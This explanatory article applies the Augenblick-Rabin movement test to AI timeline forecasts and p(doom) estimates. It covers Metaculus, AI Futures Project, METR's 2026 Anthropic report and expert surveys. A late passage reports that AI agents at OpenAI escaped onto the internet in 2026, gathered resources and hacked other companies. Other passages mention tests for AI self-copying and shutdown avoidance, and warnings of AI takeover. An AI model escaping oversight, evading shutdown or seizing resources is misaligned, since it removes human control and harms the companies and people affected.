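The formula (2P − 1)(P − P′) is positive when a credence moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. A p(doom) that predictably climbs from 5% to 10% counts as too much movement, even if it climbs smoothly, while one that predictably sinks from 10% to 5% counts as too little movement. The formula is always zero at P = 50%, so the test would not detect a forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75%.

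### Why does a single path prove little?

Both of the paths above could belong to a coherent forecaster. Movement is never negative and its expected total is at most 0.09, so the chance of a total of 0.64 or more is at most 0.09/0.64, or 14%. The chance of this particular pattern of swings is smaller. By the rule about how far a credence can climb, each rise from 10% to 50% has at most a one-in-five chance and each fall back at most a five-in-nine chance, so all four have at most a 1.2% chance. But a critic who chooses the most suspicious pattern after seeing the record, or the most erratic of a hundred forecasters, will find unlikely patterns even if everyone is coherent. Augenblick and Rabin calculate a general cutoff of 1.64 for the total movement of someone who starts at 10%. A coherent forecaster has less than a 5% chance of exceeding it, which would take eleven of these swings.

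There is no cutoff below which movement is too small. Suppose the forecaster whose credence climbed from 50% to 100% was following a politician who would win unless they made a serious gaffe. At each step, the credence would either rise by five points or fall to zero. The chance of ten rises is 50/55 × 55/60 × … × 95/100, which is one half. In the other half of cases, a gaffe would cause one very large revision, which offsets the small movement on the smooth path. So an observer who sees only a smooth climb cannot tell whether the forecaster updated too slowly or correctly assessed a run of good news.

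The tests therefore need many paths. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with known faults and counted how often each test detected the faults. The table gives the results for sets of 100 forecasts, at a threshold that wrongly flags a coherent forecaster about 5% of the time.

| Fault | Average revision | Correlation with previous revision | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underreacts to evidence | 8% | 14% | 63% |
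| Overreacts to evidence | 3% | 14% | 62% |
| Gives too little weight to earlier evidence | 3% | 24% | 70% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is right | 52% | 6% | 6% |

The movement test is much better at detecting mistakes in how people use evidence, at least in these simulations. It is almost useless for detecting a bad starting point when the forecaster reasons well from it, and the simple average works best for that fault. If AI forecasters started with timelines that were too long, their revisions could average well above zero while their movement looked normal.

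### What has the movement test found?

In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts.

- People forecasting world events moved too much. The data covered 3,408 forecasters and 291 events between 2011 and 2014, and movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. About 64% of the forecasters moved too much. The habit was stable, since those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too.
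- A baseball website's algorithm moved slightly too little. Across 11,753 games, the movement in its live win probabilities was 7% less than the fall in uncertainty. The algorithm was still well calibrated.
- Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, came close to passing. Across 286,257 sporting events, movement was 4.6% too high, and removing the smallest trades reduced this to 1.2%.

Noise inflates movement, but it probably does not explain the first result. If the error in each report has variance σ², it adds 2σ² to the excess movement at each step. To account for the whole 20%, people with a true credence of 50% would have to misreport it by about 13 points in a typical forecast. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the movement test to AI agents and corrects for such noise.

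Betfair prices overreacted early in games and underreacted late, and these errors cancelled out to give the near-perfect overall result. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers an explanation. It found, in a laboratory experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. Early events in a game are usually weak evidence of who will win, while late events can be strong evidence. A forecaster could therefore overreact to minor AI news and underreact to a major advance, and a test that pooled all their revisions might miss both errors.

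In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied a related test to reasoning, measuring whether a language model's belief at the start predicted how that belief would change by the end. On forecasting questions, among others, the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. In Augenblick and Rabin's terms, this is too little movement, the opposite of what they found in human forecasters. Models with a stronger tendency to move this way also made less accurate forecasts.

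### Why are the tests hard to apply to AI risk?

The first obstacle is the amount of data the movement test needs. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. That takes about 34 independent questions that start at 10% and run until they resolve, since each should contribute 0.09. A revision from 5% to 10%, roughly the size of Carlsmith's, contributes 0.0025, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 such revisions. Questions about catastrophe by 2050, 2070 and 2100 are not independent, because the same events bear on all of them.

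Adding forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they react to the same news. If 500 people raised their p(doom) after the release of ChatGPT, their updates would all reflect a single surprise. Augenblick and Rabin allow for this by treating all forecasts of the same event as related when they calculate their margin of error. With that correction, a record of forecasts about only one event contains almost no independent data for testing drift.

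Most p(doom) questions also have no outcome yet, and if the answer is extinction, nobody will record it. This rules out a calibration test, though some narrower AI forecasts have come due and allow one. The other two tests can use unresolved questions, but they can mislead when only survivors can report, as with extinction. Suppose one forecaster in 2026 gives extinction by 2050 a 20% chance and another gives it 50%, each assuming a constant hazard rate. If they learn nothing except that they have survived, the first estimate should fall by about 0.8 percentage points a year and the second by about 1.5. The estimate that fell further last year will also fall further this year, so successive revisions are positively correlated when the two records are pooled, even though both forecasters are coherent. An analyst would have to correct each forecast for survival before applying the tests.

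New participants can also move a group's forecast, and Scott Alexander suggested that this might be happening on Metaculus. Suppose 100 people forecast 80%, and events then show that 10% is right. If ten newcomers a day forecast 10% and nobody updates an old forecast, the average falls to 74%, 68% and 64% over three days. Metaculus uses a less naive method than this simple average, but Alexander suspected that it did not entirely remove the problem. Following the same individuals over time avoids the problem, as long as the people who stop reporting are not the ones whose views have changed most.

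Many AI forecasts are dates. The movement test does not apply to median dates, which can drift on average even when every underlying probability is coherent. A version of it does apply to mean dates, for which a coherent forecaster's expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in the variance of their distribution. If a timeline has a standard deviation of ten years, its variance is 100 and falls to zero once the question is settled, so one ten-year revision or four five-year revisions along the way would be unremarkable. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of mean dates, however erratic, could be very likely for some coherent forecaster, so movement alone cannot show incoherence if the variance is unknown.

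## Which way have AI timeline forecasts moved?

AI timelines were much shorter in late 2026 than in 2020, but they did not shorten steadily. Several prominent forecasters moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025, then back to earlier ones in 2026.

### Metaculus and the surveys

In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus's general AI question, whose criteria include passing an adversarial Turing test and assembling a model car, was about 50 years away, or roughly 2070. According to 80,000 Hours, the forecast fell to about five years away within four years. Between early 2025 and February 2026, the median moved later, from 2031 to 2033, and the date with a 25% chance moved from 2027 to 2029. At another point in 2026, Metaculus displayed a median of November 2030.

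Part of the 2025 delay would have happened without discouraging news, because a year passed without general AI. The early 2025 dates imply a probability of about 37% that general AI would arrive by 2029, and the February 2026 dates imply 25%. If the forecasters had given general AI a 10% chance of arriving in the year between, their probability for 2029 should have fallen to (0.37 − 0.10)/0.90, or 30%, when it didn't arrive. On that assumption, the passing of the year explains about seven points of the fall, and other evidence or new participants explain about five.

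AI researchers' forecasts changed after those of Metaculus users, and in a single jump. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Each survey questioned a new sample of researchers, so these figures cannot show how many individuals changed their minds.

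Groups' forecasts still differ from each other by more than most groups have changed their own. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two forecasts from 2026. A panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 for AGI. The panel's definition requires AI to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human would cost. The annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" without defining the term. Definitions matter more as the expected date gets closer. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median estimate of the wait.

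### Forecasters with long records

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the AI evaluation group METR, gave a median forecast of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By 2022, her median was about 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have left a more detailed record of their forecasts. The table uses the medians listed in the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 figures are calculated from the project's statement that both men's forecasts had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

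| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
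| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The recent entries refer to AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, but the early ones refer to various milestones. The dates listed for Kokotajlo in 2018 and early 2020 are guesses based on the 30% and then 40% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040, while his November 2020 date was for a "point of no return". Part of the twenty-year drop in his median during 2020 therefore comes from a change in what he was forecasting. Lifland's 2021 date was for transformative AI.

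Kokotajlo's median was 2027 by December 2022 and stayed there for more than two years. Lifland recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the story's timeline was close to this median when the team began writing *AI 2027*. The median had moved to 2028 by the time they published, but moving the story back a year would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo attributed the change mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work.

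*The Guardian* and other newspapers later exaggerated how much the team had changed its mind. Their articles about the project's new model compared the old most likely year, 2027, with new medians or with the model's output. Kokotajlo's median moved by two to three years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about four.

The first revision of 2026 instead moved the forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

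Their main evidence was METR's measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. Kokotajlo revised his estimate of how quickly this horizon was doubling from every 5.5 months to every four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his requirement for an automated coder from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year.

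In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts only slightly, to November 2027 and January 2030 respectively. They had added two forecasting methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue, and were surprised when these gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method. Some of the change may also come from the group's decision, in the same update, to leave deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts.

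### METR's report and the move to 2027

Three months later the group moved much further. Its forecasts in August and November cover a more advanced milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would choose it over the best human research team in the world working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the shortest timeline in the group and gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, everyone who wrote the new forecast thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

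The most important new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with an index that combines models' scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

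METR's central estimate is that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising.

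METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up overall progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate, which is close to the original rate of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Yet in August the group had judged that events were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with AI's effect on research speed among the measures furthest behind.

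Under Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance, and under his co-authors' versions the chance was even lower. A large revision after such a surprise can be coherent. Suppose Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 a 30% chance in August and a 55% chance after reading the report. In August, a 4% chance of a 25-point rise would have added one point to his expected change. A fall of about one point in the other 96% of cases would have offset that, leaving his expected change at zero.

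The 4% itself is easier to criticise. Lifland and colleagues treat it as an error in their model and have started looking for the cause. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks forecasters in general had been slow to update. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were moving internally, and tells readers, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." Even so, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

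Others think the forecasters overreacted. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later doubted that AI caused most of the acceleration (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as a major cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments, which a company would want to increase if AI made its researchers more productive.

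The two sides also disagree about how much AI helps each researcher. Researchers need computing power as well as ideas, so AI has to speed up their work by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this would take a factor of about ten. Anthropic staff reported a factor of 12 in informal polls. Tadepalli finds such figures implausible, because even a factor of seven would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues, which Tadepalli calculates implies a factor of only about 1.3.

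METR's published curve supports the claim that scores were rising faster. Much less public evidence supports the 80% guess, on which the figure of 1.7 depends, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Forecasters who moved their forecasts to 2027 because of that figure were mostly trusting METR's judgment of data they could not see. If Tadepalli is right about the experiments, some of them will have to return to their earlier forecasts.

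### Do other repeat forecasters show the same pattern?

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, so they may not be typical. In April 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch published *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which compared successive forecasts from thirteen people, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. The people included Cotra, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis.

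Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though Tamay Besiroglu did not. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

This comparison avoids the problem of changing membership, but it has other weaknesses. FutureSearch treated forecasts as being about the same thing if they roughly matched "most purely cognitive labor", and admits that this was a stretch for some people. It also rounded the date of each forecast to one of four points, so a revision from January 2026 could appear under late 2025. It included only people who had published at least two precise forecasts. Someone whose view never changes has less reason to publish a second number, so the comparison may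 overstate how common revisions are.

The comparison says that its author felt able to guess the direction of their next update and took this as a reason to update immediately. That reason is insufficient, because the expected change can be zero even when one direction is more likely.

In November 2026, more forecasters shortened their timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, now expected it by 2030. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months. That warning describes a possibility and gives no median to compare with Christiano's earlier ones.

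In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded after METR's report, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a longer timeline, with a median of 2040 for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving themselves substantially without much more computing power or real-world data. METR's report contains little about that question, so a sceptic like Erdil could accept all of its findings and still have a long timeline.

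### How likely was AGI by 2036?

Median dates can drift on average even when the forecaster makes no mistake, so converting at least one series into probabilities for a fixed date is useful. Lifland's series is the most suitable because he stated a probability for 2036 on two early occasions. The later figures in the table are estimates based on a constant hazard rate fitted to each median, with "by 2036" meaning by the start of that year.

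| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Probability by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | more than 10% (stated) |
| July 2022 | 2050 | about 20% (stated) |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 44% |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 52% |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 64% |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 70% |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 60% |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 52% |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 54% |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | 61% |

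The estimates are rough. For July 2022, the same method would give 28% instead of the 20% that Lifland stated. In August 2026, he gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070, even though his median was January 2030. The highest figures in the table are therefore probably too high, but the pattern of a long rise, a fall and a new rise does not depend on them.

In the table, Lifland's median moved by ten years between 2021 and July 2022, but his probability for 2036 rose by only about ten points. Between April and November 2025, his median moved by four years and the probability fell by about eighteen points. Under the assumed hazard rate, the passing of seven months accounts for only two of those eighteen points.

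If Lifland's probability in 2021 was close to 10%, he should have thought there was at most a one-in-five chance that it would ever reach 50%. In July 2022, when his probability was 20%, he should have put that chance at two in five at most. Neither figure is low enough to show that he was incoherent, and his early forecasts may have been about a slightly different kind of AI. But many other people made the same large upward revision, and they cannot all have expected it.

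### How one-directional is the record?

Over the whole period, the medians of Metaculus, Kokotajlo and Lifland all moved decades earlier. This happened even though time passing without AGI can only have pushed the dates later, and even though a long tail of late dates, like Lifland's, tends to make a median move later on average as the forecaster learns more.

The direction was much harder to predict within a single year. The Metaculus, Kokotajlo and Lifland medians all moved later during 2025, although someone extrapolating from the previous four years would probably have predicted another year of shortening. Someone who extrapolated from 2025 in January 2026, and so expected timelines to keep lengthening, would also have been wrong.

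Kokotajlo's revisions came in runs. Four moved his forecasts earlier, the next four moved them later, and the last three moved them earlier again. These eleven revisions comprise the changes to his AGI medians up to April 2026 and then the August and November changes on the narrower milestones. Only two of the ten revisions after the first reversed the direction of the one before. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been about a 5% chance of two or fewer reversals.

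Sluggish updating produces this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of it. The later moves in 2025 were small, and the project recorded Kokotajlo's "end of 2029", "around 2030" and "December 2030" as three revisions. If he had spoken about his timeline only once that year, most of the run would disappear. A coherent forecaster's median can also be more likely to move one way than the other.

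Changes in who forecasts on Metaculus may have affected the size of its moves, but they cannot explain the main pattern, because individuals who forecast repeatedly moved in the same directions. Their forecasts moved earlier until about 2024, later in 2025 and, for everyone who revised, earlier in the first months of 2026. But there are fewer independent observations here than forecasters, because they were all responding to the same few surprises, such as ChatGPT in 2022 and the coding agents of early 2026. With so few surprises, a run of bad luck in one direction could still explain the six-year shift.

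## Which way have stated probabilities of AI catastrophe moved?

Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe have not clearly risen or fallen as timelines have shortened. When AI researchers answered the same question in different years, the median answer stayed the same. Individual forecasters have revised their numbers in both directions, and many of the best-known figures come from single remarks with no comparable earlier or later number.

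### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In each survey, respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The two later surveys also asked about extinction directly (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause this. In 2023, a third group gave the probability that AI advances would cause it within 100 years. The 2016 figure in the table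 comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if machines surpass humans at every task | 2016 | | | 5% |
| | 2022 | 559 | 14% | 5% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
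| Extinction or disempowerment from loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

No median changed, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The means for the direct questions moved by about a point or less, but the 2022 samples were small. For the question about AI advances, the difference in means has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a real change of three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

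The largest change in the table is the five-point fall in the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes. Respondents gave slightly less probability to extremely good and extremely bad outcomes combined, so this fall may not show growing optimism.

The wording of the question affected the answers more than the year did. Respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the broader category includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely.

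### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has put similar questions to several panels. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

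The tournament also asked about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its current expert panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which the institute published in September, reports forecasts by four leading AI models. The table gives the median for each group.

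| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 was less than half as high in 2026 as in 2022. Four years without a catastrophe can explain at most 0.3 percentage points of the seven-point difference, because the 2022 experts had assigned so little of the risk to the years before 2030. The change in respondents could explain the rest. The 2022 tournament's experts included people who specialise in threats to human survival, while the 2026 panel also includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders.

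The institute plans to update the AI models' forecasts regularly, but the forecasters will change too. It uses the four highest-scoring models from different families, so new models will replace old ones. The four launch models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so replacing one of them could move the median even if no model changed its forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute did ask the same people one question twice, but it was about the size of AI's impact, not about harm. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, then did so again nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On this scale, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. A larger impact could be good or bad, so these rises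 do not imply a higher p(doom).

### Sceptics and worriers

The institute's best evidence of individual revisions comes from a smaller study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. For eight weeks, the participants debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

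The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and its mean from 28.4% to 23.8%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why their forecasts remained so far apart.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. If the revisions had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of all six going the same way would have been about 3%. But they were not independent, because the participants were following the same news. Three of the six attributed their lower estimates to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. Their estimates fell from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20%, and from 21% to 18%. A fourth participant had moved some probability from existential catastrophe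 to an AI takeover that would not meet the study's definition of such a catastrophe.

GPT-4 came out shortly before the study began, but it did not lead anyone in the concerned group to raise their estimate. One explanation is that they already expected rapid progress in AI, so the new model surprised them less than the good news that politicians were taking the risk seriously so soon.

### What would change their minds?

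The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was a report by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if such a report appeared, and the concerned group less worried if it did not. But on average, learning whether it appeared would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

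The groups differed on which other events mattered most. Sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies would develop and whether AI systems would seek power in harmful ways. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from most improvements in its capabilities.

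Some of the behaviour the sceptics asked about has since occurred. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet in 2026, worked together to acquire resources and began hacking other companies in July. These incidents come much closer to a real-world demonstration of power-seeking than anything available in 2023. They do not by themselves settle the question about METR, which also requires a system to be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

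It is too early to say how much the incidents have changed experts' estimates. The 2026 expert panel finished its forecasts in June, before the hacking began, and OpenAI did not disclose the events until the end of July. The AI models made their forecasts in September, but that was the first edition, so there are no earlier forecasts to compare.

A coherent sceptic might not move very far. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening, about as informative as the better events in the study. If the event happened, the sceptic would rise to about 3.4%, still far below the concerned group. If it didn't, they would fall to 0.4%.

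### Individual forecasters

Few well-known people have given two dated probabilities for the same catastrophe. Carlsmith is one, and his estimate rose from 5% to above 10%. Thorstad's fell, but he did not give a new number. In the 2023 study, several anonymous participants lowered their estimates, while five of the concerned group ended with the estimate they started with.

Published lists of p(doom) figures are a poor guide to how people's estimates have changed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46% for Christiano, 20% for Bengio, 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, without dates or a common definition. Bengio's 20% matches a 2023 remark, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which he gave a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic".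 The list may have repeated that remark, so the match does not show that his view stayed the same.

Rewording a forecast can make it look as if the forecaster's view has changed, as Amodei's estimates show. He once put the risk of a disaster "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute cited his 2025 estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If both descriptions are accurate, he became much more worried, because extinction is a narrower outcome than a civilisational catastrophe. But he may have meant much the same thing both times.

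P(doom) received wide news coverage in September 2026 after a warning from Anthropic, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10%. This is far higher than the expert panel's 2% for a much less severe catastrophe by 2050, but one figure cannot show whether Hubinger's estimate had risen.

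The warnings of November 2026 are also hard to compare with earlier figures. Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover but gave no overall probability to compare with the 46% listed for him. Mowshowitz described humanity losing control of its future during 2027 as realistic but unlikely, and also gave no number.

### Definitions, respondents and rounding

Changing the definition of catastrophe can change an estimate more than years of news can. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their median for existential catastrophe. When they asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, so most of the disagreement between the two groups disappeared.

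Some definitions are much looser still. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted an event as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. A headline about "catastrophic AI risk" could refer to these estimates or to the other expert panel's 0.3% for the same year.

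The choice of respondents matters just as much. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees at a Harvard event answered a version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. They had chosen to attend, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, so the difference does not show that opinion had shifted since 2023.

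The answer format can have an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

When respondents round their estimates, the median can stay the same even if many of them change their answers. Suppose that 40 of 100 respondents say 1%, 25 say 5% and 35 say 10%. If 14 of those at 5% moved to 10%, the median would still be 5%. The mean would rise by only 0.7 points, too little to detect in a survey with a few hundred answers.

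Rounding can also exaggerate a change. If someone's credence rises six points, from 7% to 13%, and they report it to the nearest 5%, their published figure rises ten points, from 5% to 15%.

### Can p(doom) stay level while timelines shorten?

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only after AGI arrives. If AGI by a given deadline becomes more likely, p(doom) for that deadline can stay level only if the conditional risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe given AGI by then, falls in proportion. The table shows how the conditional risk must change for hypothetical forecasters who keep p(doom) at 5% while their median date for AGI moves from 2060 in their 2022 forecast to 2033 in their 2026 forecast. Each forecast assumes a constant hazard rate. Each row is for a different forecaster, who gives p(doom) for that row's deadline only.

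| Deadline for p(doom) | Probability of AGI, 2022 → 2026 | Conditional risk, 2022 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 23% → 63% | 22% → 8% |
| 2050 | 40% → 91% | 13% → 6% |
| 2100 | 76% → 99.9% | 7% → 5% |

The forecaster with the 2036 deadline has to cut their estimate of the risk if AGI arrives by almost two-thirds, while the forecaster with the 2100 deadline has to cut theirs by only about a quarter, because AGI was already likely to arrive by 2100.

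The effect is smaller still for people who were already confident that powerful AI would come this century. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's median probability of powerful AI by 2100 was 88%. If someone with that forecast had a p(doom) of 20% and became certain that powerful AI was coming, their p(doom) would rise to only about 23%, assuming the conditional risk stayed the same.

Most of the AI Impacts questions have no deadline, so researchers' p(doom) need not have changed when their timelines shortened by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The same machines would not necessarily be more dangerous if they arrived sooner.

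Many experts, however, think faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the 2026 panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Suppose an expert accepts both figures, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 60%. Their p(doom) should rise from 4% to 6.8%. To stay at 4%, they would have to cut both conditional estimates by about two-fifths, to roughly 1.2% and 5.9%.

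Some evidence suggests that estimates of the conditional risk have fallen. The AI Impacts question about extremely bad outcomes assumes that machines have surpassed humans, so it measures conditional risk directly, and its mean fell from 14% to 9% as timelines shortened. The concerned participants who lowered their estimates because of the response to AI risk made a similar change. But the AI Impacts median stayed at 5%, and the 2023 respondents gave a mean of 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment without that assumption, higher than the 9% they gave for extremely bad outcomes with it. Those answers are hard to reconcile, so the fall in the mean is weak evidence that researchers came to think advanced AI would be safer.

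## Have AI forecasts that came due missed in one direction?

AI forecasts that have come due often underestimated technical progress, but not always. Forecasts about money, hardware and public attention have missed in both directions.

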